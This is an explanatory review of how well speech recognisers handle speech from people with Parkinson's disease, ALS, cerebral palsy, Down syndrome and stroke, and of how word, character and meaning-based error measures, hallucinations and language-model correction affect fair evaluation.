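# Speech recognition accuracy across neurological speech disorders, and how to measure it fairly

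## Neurological speech disorders and the recordings used to test recognisers

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is the conversion of recorded speech into text by computer. Dictation programs, voice assistants, telephone services and live captions depend on it. A modern recogniser gets nearly every word right for most people who speak a widely used language, but makes far more mistakes when damage to the nervous system has changed a person's speech. Word error rate (WER) is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in a human-made reference transcript. In *Community-Supported Shared Infrastructure in Support of Speech Accessibility*, Hasegawa-Johnson, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested a recogniser with a WER of 3.4% on typical speakers and found that its WER was 36.3% on recordings of 42 people with Parkinson's disease.

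Researchers now have recordings from dozens or hundreds of people with each of five conditions: Parkinson's disease (PD); amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), in which the nerve cells that control the muscles die; cerebral palsy, a lifelong movement disorder that follows damage to the developing brain; Down syndrome, a genetic condition; and stroke. Recognisers work better for some of these groups than for others, and within a group they can work well for one person and hardly at all for another. Researchers need to define the groups clearly before they can measure these differences or judge whether a system is fair.

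### Aetiology, type, severity and intelligibility

The disorder these conditions share is dysarthria, speech made unclear by weak, slow, stiff or badly coordinated speech muscles after damage to the nervous system. A person with dysarthria chooses the right word but has trouble moving the muscles to say it. *Dysarthria in Adults*, a reference page for clinicians from the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA), lists the aspects of speech it can affect: breathing, voice, resonance, articulation and prosody (the melody, stress and timing of speech).

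The aetiology of a speech disorder is the condition that causes it, such as Parkinson's disease or a stroke. The type of dysarthria is the pattern of muscle trouble that a trained listener hears. Clinicians still identify the type with a system that Darley, Aronson and Brown published in 1969. The listener rates 38 features of speech on a seven-point scale, and speakers are sorted by the features that cluster together (Rowe, Gutz and colleagues, *Characterizing Dysarthria Diversity for Automatic Speech Recognition*, 2022). The muscles are weak in flaccid dysarthria, stiff in spastic dysarthria and badly coordinated in ataxic dysarthria. Movements are too small and too slow in hypokinetic dysarthria, while hyperkinetic dysarthria involves unwanted extra ones. Many people have a mixture of types. Rowe and colleagues add that the system relies entirely on listeners' judgement and may be too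 coarse and unreliable to capture the full range of speakers.

The same type of dysarthria can have different causes. For example, cerebral palsy and traumatic brain injury can both produce spastic dysarthria. One diagnostic label can also cover several types. The Speech Accessibility Project (SAP), a University of Illinois effort that has built the largest English collection of such speech, groups some people with related diseases under PD. One of these diseases, progressive supranuclear palsy, can make speech hypokinetic, spastic and ataxic at once.

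Severity is how strongly a person's speech is affected overall, usually as rated by a clinician. Intelligibility is how much of the speech listeners understand, which clinicians typically report as the percentage of words a listener identifies correctly. It is one component of severity, and the two can differ. SAP's clinicians score each feature from 1 (within normal limits) to 7 (most severe), so a high intelligibility score means the speech is hard to understand. In the project's first release, which held only speakers with PD, 76% of the 5,342 rated recordings got a 1 for intelligibility. Only 320 (6%) got a 1 for naturalness, which concerns rhythm and melody. Most of these recordings therefore sounded affected but were still easy to follow. *Augmenting Dysarthric Speech Severity Assessment with MOS Supervision* (2026) shows the same contrast in a later SAP release that covers all five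 conditions, with intelligibility ratings clustered at the mildest level and naturalness ratings more spread out.

How much a speech disorder disables a person depends not only on its severity but also, as ASHA points out, on what the person needs to communicate and in which settings. A mild dysarthria may disable someone who lectures for a living more than a moderate one disables a retired person.

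### What the five conditions do to speech

Parkinson's disease (PD) usually causes hypokinetic dysarthria. The voice is quiet, flat and often breathy, sometimes close to a whisper, and the tongue and lips stop short of their targets. If the lips do not close fully for a /p/, a faint hiss replaces the short silence that normally comes before the burst of air. Vowels drift towards a neutral "uh". Speakers vary a great deal, however. Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues show one speaker with PD who says 16 syllables in two seconds, another who says four in the same time, and a third who makes about ten attempts at the first sound of "grocery" within a second.

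ALS typically causes a mixed flaccid-spastic dysarthria. Weak muscles cannot build up the air pressure needed for sounds such as /p/, /k/ and /f/, and air escapes through the nose, so "toe" may come out as "no". Recognisers' errors reflect these problems. Rowe and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Shor and others in which /p/, /k/ and /f/ were among the sounds most often dropped by a recogniser adapted to speakers with ALS, and /m/ and /n/ accounted for 17% of the sounds it wrongly substituted or inserted. Such evidence is scarce because most studies pool speakers with different types of dysarthria. ALS is also progressive, and a person's speech can decline over months or even weeks.

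People with cerebral palsy often have spastic dysarthria, and they most often mispronounce fricatives such as /s/, which require the tongue to hold a narrow gap. Others with cerebral palsy have involuntary movements, or both spasticity and involuntary movements, and their speech tends to differ accordingly.

Down syndrome affects speech in several ways. Motor development is slower, the tongue and larynx differ in shape, and many people also have difficulty with the sound system of the language, so their errors tend to vary from one attempt to the next. The 1969 rating system did not cover the condition, so SAP selected 18 features of its own for it. Down syndrome also commonly affects vocabulary and grammar, so SAP gives these participants shorter sentences with simpler words and leaves out the passages from novels that people with PD read. This difference in reading material matters for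 any comparison of the two groups' error rates.

Stroke has the most varied effects of the five, because they depend on where the damage is. About 70% of stroke patients have some dysarthria when they leave hospital. A stroke can also cause apraxia of speech, which is difficulty planning speech movements without any muscle weakness, and aphasia, a disorder of language itself. *NUVA*, a paper on software that checks whether people with aphasia have named a picture correctly, illustrates the difference between dysarthria and aphasia with the word "spoon". A person with dysarthria finds the word but says something like "poon", while a person with aphasia may be unable to find the word even if they can pronounce it perfectly. Some patients have both disorders, like the one in the case report *Tailored automatic speech recognition in global aphasia with dysarthria*. If someone with aphasia clearly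 says the wrong word, a recogniser that writes it down has made no error, but the transcript still doesn't convey what the person meant.

The same person can also sound different from one day to the next. Fatigue makes speech worse, and levodopa, the standard drug for PD, can improve voice quality, pitch variation and articulation. In people with ataxic dysarthria, speech may vary even when they repeat the same sentence.

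### How a recogniser learns, and why typical speech is not enough

A recogniser learns from recordings paired with transcripts. Software cuts the sound into very short slices, and a neural network converts these into probabilities for letters or pieces of words. Training compares this output with the correct transcript and adjusts the network's internal numbers, often hundreds of millions of them, to make the correct text slightly more probable. Over a great deal of speech, the network learns which sounds go with which letters and which words tend to follow one another. Whisper, the OpenAI recogniser that many studies use for comparison, was trained on 680,000 hours of audio. Hardly any of that helps it recognise a /p/ that hisses or a vowel that has drifted to "uh", because the sound is very different from the examples of the intended word and may be closer to those of another. Knowledge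 of likely word sequences can correct some of the resulting errors, but Rowe and colleagues still expect distorted sounds to reduce accuracy substantially.

Error rates also vary among people without a disability. Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues cite an older experiment in which rates for such English speakers ran from 1.1% to 7.4%, depending on how closely each person's speech resembled the training recordings. In *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026) ran Whisper on commands that 83 older adults, some with dementia, had read to an Amazon Alexa device. They found that loudness, voice quality and the share of time spent in pauses all predicted accuracy. Dementia is not one of the five conditions above, but quiet or rough voices also occur in dysarthria.

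One remedy is to train a recogniser for a single person. In a 2021 study by Green and others, summarised by Rowe and colleagues, personal models had an error rate of 4.6% on short phrases, against 31% for a general one. This requires hours of recording by people who may tire easily and whose speech may be changing. The alternative is to fine-tune an existing recogniser, which means training it further on speech from many other people with similar disorders. Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues trained one version of the same underlying network on 960 hours of audiobooks and another on 151 hours of speech from 190 people with PD. On 42 other people with PD, the audiobook version had a word error rate of 36.3%, and the version trained on PD speech had 23.7%.

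### From a handful of speakers to more than a thousand

For years hardly anyone could run such an experiment, because the recordings did not exist in a shareable form. English-language work in the 2000s and 2010s relied on three small collections. Nemours contains 74 sentences from each of ten men. UA-Speech contains isolated words spoken by people with cerebral palsy, and TORGO contains words and sentences spoken by people with cerebral palsy or ALS. Publications disagree on how many speakers UA-Speech and TORGO contain. Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues count 19 speakers with dysarthria in UA-Speech and seven in TORGO. *CANDOR* (Muller, Roberts and colleagues, 2026), an inventory of 61 speech collections in 17 languages, lists 15 and eight. By either count, the collections are so small that one unusual speaker can shift the result for a whole condition.

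Recognisers improved slowly on such data. The first published error rate on the standard UA-Speech test was 69.2%, and by 2023 the best was 17.8%, a fall by a factor of nearly four. Across the standard collections, Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues calculate that the lowest error rates fell by a factor of three for dysarthric speech between 2008 and 2023, and by a factor of five for typical speech. This comparison is rough because the figures for typical speech come from two collections, telephone conversations and the much cleaner audiobook recordings of LibriSpeech, so part of the fivefold fall probably reflects an easier test. The difference in available data is clearer. In 2015, LibriSpeech offered 960 hours from 1,100 speakers, while the largest comparable English collection of dysarthric speech still held 22 hours.

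Google's Project Euphonia gathered more than 1.5 million recordings from about 3,000 people in five languages, and this scale greatly improved its recognisers. However, the participants had not consented to distribution, so researchers outside the project have never had access to the recordings and cannot test recognisers on them.

SAP intended its collection for others to use, and its consent form allows commercial and non-commercial use provided nobody tries to identify participants. Volunteers report their own diagnosis, which the project does not check. A speech-language pathologist then listens to each volunteer and admits only those whose intelligibility or naturalness is audibly impaired. The pathologist also checks that the volunteer has a workable internet connection and can manage the task, with a helper if needed. Participants record at home on their own phone or computer, whenever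 they choose. The instructions discourage careful, performed speech: "We want to train the computer to understand your at-home voice." Each person reads or repeats 350 to 400 phrases, most of them commands for a digital assistant, and answers 50 to 80 open questions. Human transcribers with experience of dysarthric speech correct every transcript to match what the person said, and clinicians rate 30 of the recordings.

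Of the first 746 people with PD who registered for SAP, mentors judged 463 to have speech within normal limits and turned them away. An error rate for SAP's PD group therefore describes people whose speech is audibly affected, and it probably overstates the error rate for people with PD in general. SAP's practical requirements push the error rate in the opposite direction, since they tend to exclude people who are too ill or too tired to record hundreds of phrases.

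The collection began with PD alone and had 253 speakers in October 2023. Recruitment for the other four conditions started the following month, with a target of 400 people for each of the five conditions. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) used a release with 959 speakers, and Muller and colleagues count 1,233 with usable audio. The table compares their count with the number of speakers in the training and development data that SAP released for its second public competition. The competition figures come from the documentation of dys-asr's *parakeet-ctc-0.6b-sapc2*, a recogniser fine-tuned on that release.

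| Condition | SAP speakers in 2026 | Second challenge, training | Second challenge, development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 420 | 311 | 35 |
| ALS | 311 | 167 | 29 |
| Cerebral palsy | 240 | 167 | 28 |
| Down syndrome | 165 | 145 | 20 |
| Stroke | 97 | 85 | 12 |
| Total | 1,233 | 875 | 124 |

Only PD has reached the target. Stroke, the condition with the most varied effects on speech, has the fewest speakers.

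### The challenges of 2025 and 2026

SAP has used its recordings for two public competitions. Zheng, Phukon and colleagues (2025) describe the first in *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge*. It was part of the Interspeech 2025 speech conference and accepted entries until 31 January 2025. The organisers came from the University of Illinois, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and several research institutes. They divided about 415 hours of speech from 524 people into a training set (369 people), a development set (55) and two test sets (50 each). No speaker appeared in more than one set, and the scores covered only sentences that did not occur in the training data. Teams submitted their systems to a private server and never saw the test recordings.

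Twenty-two teams produced valid results. The baseline was Whisper large-v2, the best of the public recognisers that the organisers tried without fine-tuning, with a WER of 17.82% on the second hidden test set. The winning system reached 8.11%. It also came first on SemScore, which measures how much of the meaning is preserved, with 88.44 against Whisper's 75.85. The winning team, from Toyohashi University of Technology in Japan, fine-tuned a public NVIDIA recogniser called Parakeet, cut long recordings into sentences and averaged several versions of the resulting model. The other leading teams also fine-tuned public recognisers. Much of the improvement thus came from training existing systems on the right kind of speech. Fine-tuning did not guarantee success, though, and ten of the 22 teams failed to beat the original Whisper on WER. The results mainly reflect accuracy on PD speech, because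 people with PD recorded about three-quarters of the test audio.

The second challenge, SAPC2, is one of 16 competitions selected for the 2026 programme of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It has more speakers than the first challenge and a better balance of conditions. One track accepts systems of any size. The other is for streaming recognisers, which produce text while the person is still talking, and scores them on delay as well as accuracy. The main measure of accuracy is character error rate (CER), which counts wrong letters instead of wrong words. Teams share $10,000 if no rival's system beats theirs on both speed and accuracy.

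The available results come from the first hidden test set. Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026) report in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* that their best entry, another fine-tuned Parakeet, had a CER of 7.81%, against 15.26% for the official baseline. The word error rates were 11.69% and 21.53%. Comparing with this baseline somewhat overstates the improvement. According to dys-asr, a smaller public version of Parakeet had a word error rate of 17.45% on the same test without fine-tuning. The best entry's word error rate is about a third lower than that, but nearly half the official baseline's.

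dys-asr also documents how fine-tuning can go wrong. The SAPC2 transcripts include, in square brackets, the interview questions that participants saw on screen but did not read aloud. An early version of the group's recogniser, trained on transcripts with those questions left in, learned to write out questions that nobody had asked. Its error rate on the first hidden test set was 32.08%, far worse than that of the public model it started from.

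The speakers tested in 2026 differ from those tested in 2025, and only 13 of the 193 speakers in the new hidden test sets have PD, so the rise from 8.11% to 11.69% does not mean that recognisers have got worse. The prizes depend on the second of those sets, and the organisers had not yet released the results for that set when Nguyen and colleagues published their paper in November 2026.

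## Word errors and preserved meaning as measures of accuracy

An error rate depends on the recogniser and on how the testers count errors. For example, testers must choose how many errors to count when a speaker stutters, or when the recogniser outputs a paragraph that nobody spoke. These choices barely affect the score of someone whose speech the recogniser transcribes almost perfectly, but they can greatly change the score of a person with severe dysarthria.

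### Counting wrong words and letters

To calculate WER, a program lines up the recogniser's output with the reference transcript in whatever way needs the fewest corrections. With S for substitutions (wrong words), D for deletions (missing words), I for insertions (added words) and N for the length of the reference in words, the formula is:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

CER has the same formula, except that S, D, I and N count characters.

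Alsayegh and Masood (2026), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, tested eight commercial systems in September 2025 on 732 recordings of the eight TORGO speakers with dysarthria. One of their examples contains all three kinds of word error. The speaker read "She wore warm, fleecy, woolen overalls", and Whisper transcribed this as "Okay. She wore warm fleece overalls." Ignoring capitals and punctuation, the output has one added word ("okay"), one wrong word ("fleece" for "fleecy") and one missing word ("woolen"). The original sentence has six words, so the WER is 3/6, or 50%.

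The same reference has 36 characters, counting spaces. Turning it into Whisper's output takes five insertions ("okay" and a space) and seven deletions ("fleecy woolen" to "fleece"), so the CER is 12/36, or 33%. CER is lower than WER mainly because "fleece" is nearly right, but WER counts it as a whole-word error. Neither figure reflects that a reader would still have a fair idea of what she wore.

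WER can also exceed 100%, because a recogniser can add any number of words.

### What the challenge rules do to difficult recordings

Both SAP challenges cap the error rate of each recording at 100%. The 2025 challenge then averaged the capped rates, giving more weight to recordings with more words. The cap limits the effect of extreme failures like one Alsayegh and Masood found, in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got stuck in a loop and produced about 4,019 words for an eight-word sentence. In a simple count of errors over the whole test, that output would add about as many errors as getting 500 other eight-word sentences completely wrong.

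The cap discards information about the people with the most severe dysarthria. In Alsayegh and Masood's test, 27.8% of outputs for severe speakers reached 100%, against 0.6% for mild speakers. Errors beyond that point don't count, so a system that used to add three false sentences and now adds one may score no better. A blank output also scores 100%, the same as a page of invented text, even though a speaker who sees a blank knows to try again, while an invented sentence may go out as their message.

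Whisper has been known to invent text since at least 2023. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short recordings of people with and without aphasia through OpenAI's service in spring 2023. They transcribed every recording twice, because invented passages tended to differ between runs, and checked suspicious transcripts by hand. They found invented phrases or sentences in 187 recordings (1.4%). Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, for instance because they described violence or made up a health problem.

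One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper transcribed this as "Take the bread and add butter", then added a line from a recipe, "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." With two wrong words and nine added ones against six spoken words, the WER is 183%, which the cap reduces to 100%.

Invented text was more common for people who were silent for a larger share of the recording. Recordings of speakers with aphasia lasted 15.5 seconds on average, twice as long as those of the comparison group, and contained fewer words. Many people with dysarthria also speak slowly or pause often. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) adds weak voices as a risk factor, which makes the problem relevant to Parkinson's disease. The cap therefore overstates a recogniser's accuracy most for slow and quiet speakers, because their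 recordings are the most likely to produce invented text.

Later versions of Whisper still invent text. The same 2026 paper cites a test in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech. WER cannot be calculated for such a recording because the formula divides by the number of words in the reference, which is zero. According to *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), Whisper invents text noticeably more often when a recording is longer than 30 seconds.

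Healthcare Brew (2024) reported that Koenecke's team found no such invented text in the services of Google, Amazon, AssemblyAI and RevAI. But in a later test by Alsayegh and Masood, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is built on a large language model, produced text in a language other than English for 38 of 284 recordings of severely impaired speech. It transcribed "Usually minus several buttons" as "Lygau mae sawl bacyns". A short instruction to transcribe the English speech word for word prevented most of these failures, and GPT-4o's WER on severely impaired speech fell from 60.1% to between 52.9% and 54.5%.

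SAP's transcribers mark stutters and self-corrections, so the organisers can prepare one reference that includes them and one that leaves them out. The scoring program compares the output with both and keeps the lower error rate. The organisers chose this rule because some applications need every repetition, while others need only the sentence the person meant to say.

*Aligning ASR Evaluation with Human and LLM Judgments* (Phukon, Zheng and Hasegawa-Johnson, 2025) includes an example of how much the choice of reference can affect WER. A speaker asked a device to "set the air condition ditioning to sev seventy eight", and the final transcript was "set the air conditioning conditioning to seventy eight". Its WER is 33% against the word-for-word reference. Against a clean reference of seven words, the only error would be one extra word, for a WER of 14%.

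Zheng and colleagues report that, on the second hidden test set of the 2025 challenge, 11.86% of the original Whisper's outputs scored better against the clean reference, 3.48% scored better against the full one, and the rest scored the same against both. The choice of reference must matter much more for people like the seven SAP speakers who produced extremely long runs of stutters.

Scores under this rule don't show which version a user will get. A recogniser may clean up one sentence, keep every repetition in the next, and score perfectly on both. The difference matters when another program reads the transcript. *Mind the Pause* (2026) found that language models were worse at answering questions and translating when the transcripts contained repetitions and false starts.

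Before scoring, the organisers also normalise the text, which means they put the output and reference into the same format so that harmless differences don't count as errors. Under the 2025 rules, they spelled out numbers, removed most punctuation and put everything in capitals. SAPC2 uses a normaliser adapted from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In Alsayegh and Masood's test, Whisper wrote "Well, he's nearly 93 years old" where the reference had "he is" and "ninety-three". Their normaliser treats the two sentences as identical. In a literal comparison, with "ninety three" counted as two words, there would be four errors in eight words.

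Normalisation matters most for speakers with mild dysarthria, because their error rates are low and formatting differences can make up much of them. The exact scheme seems less important. When Alsayegh and Masood spelled numbers out instead of writing them as digits, WER changed by at most 0.7 percentage points at any severity.

One detail of the 2025 rules works against people who are very hard to understand. When a transcriber could not make out a word, the organisers put "UNK" in the reference, so a recogniser would be marked wrong for writing the right word instead of "UNK". When the transcriber guessed a word, the guess was treated as correct. Both presumably happen more often with severe dysarthria, so part of a severe speaker's error rate may come from the transcriber's difficulty understanding the speech.

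### How much an error changes the meaning

WER gives every word the same importance, whether or not an error changes the meaning. A recogniser that drops "please" from "Come right back please" and one that turns "I have a headache" into "I have a head" both make one error in four words, but only the second loses the message.

These examples come from *Assessing ASR Model Quality on Disordered Speech using BERTScore* (Tobin, Li and colleagues, 2022), a Google study in which speech-language pathologists judged 3,473 errors that personalised recognisers had made for 15 people with ALS, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome and other conditions. The pathologists first read the output alone and guessed what the person had meant, then read the reference transcript and rated how much each error changed the meaning. They judged that 25% of the errors left the meaning intact, 23% mostly preserved it and 53%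 changed it significantly.

The recognisers in this study had word error rates of roughly 15–20%, which would be poor for typical speech. Yet 15 people who had used such recognisers for several months said they could control devices at home, dictate emails and talk with friends and family. Tobin and colleagues worried that companies might hold back useful products because of a high word error rate.

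They proposed BERTScore as an additional measure. It relies on BERT, a language model that represents each word or piece of a word as a list of numbers. The numbers depend on the surrounding sentence, and words with similar uses get similar numbers. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each word in the reference, find the most similar word in the output, and average these similarities. The result is the recall, R.
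2. Do the same in the other direction, starting from the words in the output. The result is the precision, P.
3. Combine the two as BERTScore = 2 × P × R / (P + R).

A perfect match scores 1. Tobin and colleagues also gave rarer words more weight. The output without "please" scored 0.86 and the one with "head" scored 0.69, although both had the same WER. Across all the errors, BERTScore predicted the pathologists' ratings better than WER did, and the two together predicted them better than either alone. But the evidence comes from only 15 speakers, and only 5% of the errors were rated by two pathologists.

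BERTScore handles negation badly. Phukon and colleagues compared "The project deadline is flexible" with "The project deadline is not flexible" and got a score of 0.8741. The score is high because every word except "not" has a nearly perfect match in the other sentence. BERTScore can also fail on single words. *SeMaScore* (Sasindran, Yelchuri and Prabhakar, 2024) reports a score of 0.98 for "Something" when the speaker had said "Smoking".

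Their alternative, SeMaScore, also takes spelling into account. It matches stretches of the two texts by their letters, so that "sand wich" lines up with "sandwich". For each pair, it multiplies the similarity of meaning by the share of letters that match, and it gives more weight to the parts that contribute most to the sentence. "Something" for "Smoking" scores 0.3.

Two language specialists checked 600 transcripts of TORGO speech and picked out those whose meaning was entirely different from the original. BERTScore averaged 0.90 on these and SeMaScore averaged 0.68. SeMaScore distinguishes bad transcripts more clearly, but 0.68 is still high for a sentence with the wrong meaning.

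### How SemScore works

To detect contradictions, the 2025 challenge used SemScore, a three-part measure that Phukon and colleagues had developed for SAP.

The first part is entailment. Sentence A entails sentence B if B must be true whenever A is. A language model trained on labelled sentence pairs estimates the probability that the output and the reference entail each other. "Flexible" and "not flexible" contradict each other, so this part should be close to zero for the sentences about the deadline.

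BERTScore is the second part. The third compares how the two texts sound, using Soundex, an old code for filing surnames by pronunciation. It keeps the first letter of a word, drops the vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, with one digit for each group of similar sounds. "Spell" becomes S140 and "feel" becomes F400. A standard formula for comparing strings then measures how closely the codes agree. Sound matters because a reader can often recover the intended word from one that sounds like it. The full formula is:

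SemScore = 0.40 × entailment + 0.28 × BERTScore + 0.32 × Soundex similarity

The challenge reports the result on a scale from 0 to 100.

Phukon and colleagues chose the weights that best predicted the average rating from six people. Each person rated the same 100 pairs of outputs and references from 1 to 5 for how well the output conveyed the speaker's meaning. To test the method, the researchers repeatedly fitted the weights on 80 pairs and predicted the ratings of the other 20. The predictions correlated with the human ratings at 0.89, higher than any of the single measures they compared. The raters' scores correlated with one another at between 0.78 and 0.93, so the formula did about as well as could be expected.

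A hundred pairs are enough to show that the combination works, but too few to estimate the weights precisely. A rough calculation from the paper's significance tests puts the BERTScore weight between about 0.1 and 0.5, and the Soundex weight between about 0.15 and 0.5. The difference between the reported weights, 0.32 for Soundex and 0.28 for BERTScore, is therefore too small to support Phukon and colleagues' conclusion that similarity of sound matters more than similarity of meaning.

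The weights also seem very likely to rest on the speech of at most 21 people, all with Parkinson's disease. The paper's experiments used the validation part of SAP's first release (October 2023), which included only speakers with that condition, and *Robust Cross-Etiology and Speaker-Independent Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2025) reports 21 speakers in that part. The limit of 21 assumes that the 100 pairs came from the same recordings.

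The weights may carry over to other conditions, because the raters judged written text and a speaker's diagnosis could influence them only through the sentences and errors they saw. But these differ between conditions. People with Down syndrome read shorter and simpler sentences in SAP. People with ALS may have "toe" transcribed as "no", and Soundex penalises such changes of first letter. Entailment also suits commands poorly, since they are neither true nor false, and they made up 67% of the sentences in the 2023 release.

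Nobody appears to have repeated the ratings for each of the five conditions. Until someone does, SemScore is a reasonable general guide for SAP speech, but small differences in score between conditions mean little.

### One sentence and 29 systems

Zheng and colleagues give an example in which WER and SemScore rank two systems from the 2025 challenge in opposite order. The speaker asked "how do you spell exercise". The table adds the CER, counted by hand with spaces included.

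| Output | WER | CER | SemScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| how do you feel exercise | 20% | 12% | 41.84 |
| how to spell exercise | 40% | 20% | 90.36 |

The first output has only one wrong word, but the request depends on that word. The second has one wrong word and one missing word, but a voice assistant would still answer it correctly. Entailment accounts for much of the gap in SemScore. An output with no entailment can score at most 60, and a score of 90.36 requires an entailment value of at least 0.76.

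In the same paper, WER and SemScore agreed almost perfectly across 29 systems, with a correlation of −0.96. The correlation is negative because a low WER is good and a low SemScore is bad. This does not contradict the example, which is a single sentence from the pair of systems on which the two measures disagreed most. The correlation compares averages over thousands of recordings, in which such cases largely cancel out. The systems also differed widely in quality, and one that gets far more words wrong will nearly always lose more of the meaning.

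SemScore adds little to WER when one system is much better than another, and more when they are close. Seven of the 22 teams got their best WER and best SemScore from different versions of their system. Seventeen teams beat the original Whisper large-v2 on SemScore, but only 12 beat it on WER. On the second hidden test set, Whisper large-v3 had a WER five points higher than large-v2 (22.81% against 17.82%), yet their SemScores were practically the same (75.89 and 75.85).

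The choice of measure can also change which system looks best for a group of speakers. Phukon and colleagues compared a small version of Whisper with a recogniser fine-tuned on PD speech. For speakers of medium severity, the fine-tuned system had a much lower WER (29.84% against 39.29%), but Whisper had a slightly higher BERTScore (0.635 against 0.609). The fine-tuned system's mistakes tended to sound like the right word, while Whisper's were closer in meaning.

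Alsayegh and Masood argue against separate measures of meaning. Even for single recordings, they found a correlation of −0.95 between WER and BERTScore. Of the 1,857 outputs in which at least half the words were wrong, only 23 (1.2%) still had a high BERTScore. Tobin's pathologists, by contrast, judged that nearly half of all errors preserved the meaning, but they were assessing personalised recognisers that got most words right. In addition, 12% of those errors were differences of format that Alsayegh and Masood's normaliser would mostly have removed. When a recogniser gets half the words wrong, the meaning is usually lost and WER is enough to show it. A measure of meaning is most useful when a transcript has only a few errors and its meaning depends on which words they affect.

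### Correction by language models

Developers increasingly pass a recogniser's output to a language model for correction, which makes the choice of measure more important. *Exploring Generative Error Correction for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (La Quatra, Koudounas and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind from the 2025 challenge. Whisper produced 20 possible transcripts of each recording, and five that differed from one another went to a language model trained to work out the correct sentence from them. For one recording, Whisper's first choice was "My favorite play is the one that's set on Monday". The language model found the correct version, "My favorite pet is the one that sits on my lap", further down the list.

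Correction gave a small overall gain on the second hidden test set, lowering the fine-tuned Whisper's WER from 13.04% to 12.89% and raising its SemScore from 81.89 to 82.16. The WER for single words stayed at 63.08%. The system turned "football" into "What law?" and "tape" into "Hey". A single word gives a language model no context, and the system seemed biased toward complete phrases.

Single words hardly affect the overall result, because they made up only 130 of more than 21,000 recordings in the development set. Alsayegh and Masood left out recordings shorter than three words. But someone who controls a device with "stop" or "yes" needs it to recognize single words.

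A language model can also make a transcript worse. Phukon and colleagues asked GPT-4, now an old model, to correct 1,441 transcripts with as few changes as possible. It reduced the average WER of the recogniser fine-tuned on PD speech from 31.11% to 24.26%, but raised Whisper's from 34.72% to 40.99%. It usually made small changes when it helped, but often wrote long passages unrelated to the original when it did harm. One speaker said "open Duolingo", which the recogniser transcribed as "open gulamnba". GPT-4 kept this and added "corrected text open gym NBA", which raised the WER from 50% to 300%.

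Training the language model on dysarthric speech makes correction safer. In *Towards Robust Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models to keep the parts where a recogniser's candidate transcripts agreed and rewrite only the uncertain parts. On 2,647 recordings of people with PD, the best model lowered WER from 13.63% to 11.78%. In the 1,080 of these recordings that the recogniser had transcribed without error, the model introduced a WER of only 0.32%. The researchers also cut off endlessly repeated phrases before scoring.

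WER can worsen even when a correction model preserves more of the meaning. One model in the test had learned correction only from typical speech. On the recordings that contained errors, it raised WER from 21.98% to 24.25%, but the entailment score rose from 55.62 to 59.90. A program that extracts details such as names and times from commands also did slightly better with the corrected transcripts.

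In transcripts that were already correct, this model introduced a WER of 5.05%. In 37.1% of the transcripts it spoiled, however, at least part of the error came from writing "I'm" for "I am" or the reverse. The normaliser that Alsayegh and Masood used would have ignored that difference.

Other researchers try to limit the changes by giving the language model the recogniser's confidence score for each word, so that it can leave reliable words unchanged, as in *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (2025). Some systems allow the language model to change more. *Re-Sonance* (2026) describes a converter that turns dysarthric Mandarin into clear synthetic speech, using a language model to fill in missing content from context. The converter worked less well for people with more severe dysarthria, because more of their speech had to be filled in.

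Fluent errors are harder to notice than garbled ones. A listener who sees "open gulamnba" knows something went wrong and can ask again. Nothing in a fluent but false sentence signals the error, and the speaker may not be able to correct it quickly. WER counts the wrong words the same way in both cases. SemScore can detect a change in meaning, but it too compares the output only with the reference and does not measure how believable a mistake looks.

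### Why the 2026 challenge counts letters

SAPC2 ranks accuracy by character error rate (CER), reports word error rate (WER) for comparison with earlier work, and lists no measure of meaning. The Speech Accessibility Project says it chose CER because it agrees better with human judgement and is sensitive to variations in pronunciation.

For the first reason, the organisers cite *Advocating Character Error Rate for Multilingual ASR Evaluation* (Thennal D K, Gopinath and colleagues, 2024). In that study, 20 people per language rated transcripts in English, Malayalam and Arabic. They scored the outputs of four recognisers for each of 50 recordings per language, and the researchers compared the raters' ranking of the four with the rankings by WER and CER. In English, the correlation with the human ranking was 0.70 for WER and 0.75 for CER. After normalisation, which both SAP challenges apply,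 the correlations fell to 0.36 for WER and 0.51 for CER, so the gap widened.

This is good evidence that CER is better than WER, at least for recordings like the study's, which lasted five seconds or more. The evidence is weaker for dysarthric speech, because the recordings came from a general collection of volunteers' speech. The study also did not test a measure of meaning, so it does not show that CER is better than one. Thennal D K and colleagues cite French research in which measures of meaning agreed best with human ratings. They rejected these measures mainly because applying them across many languages is hard, which is not a problem for SAPC2 because it is entirely in English.

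The second reason is specific to dysarthria. If someone says "spoon" and the recogniser writes "poon", WER counts the whole word as wrong, while CER counts one letter in five. CER can therefore fall as a system gets closer to the right sounds, even before it gets whole words right. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026), a study of one Czech speaker, prefers CER partly for this reason. But English spelling makes CER a rough guide to sound. If the recogniser writes "no" for "toe", only one consonant sound is wrong, but CER counts two of the three letters in "toe" as errors.

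The choice between CER and WER has made little difference to the main result of SAPC2 so far. The best entry from Nguyen and colleagues had 49% fewer errors than the official baseline by CER and 46% fewer by WER. The choice can matter when systems have similar error rates. For speakers with severe speech disorders in Alsayegh and Masood's test, AssemblyAI had a slightly lower WER than Whisper (51.8% against 52.9%), but Whisper had the lower CER (37.1% against 39.0%).

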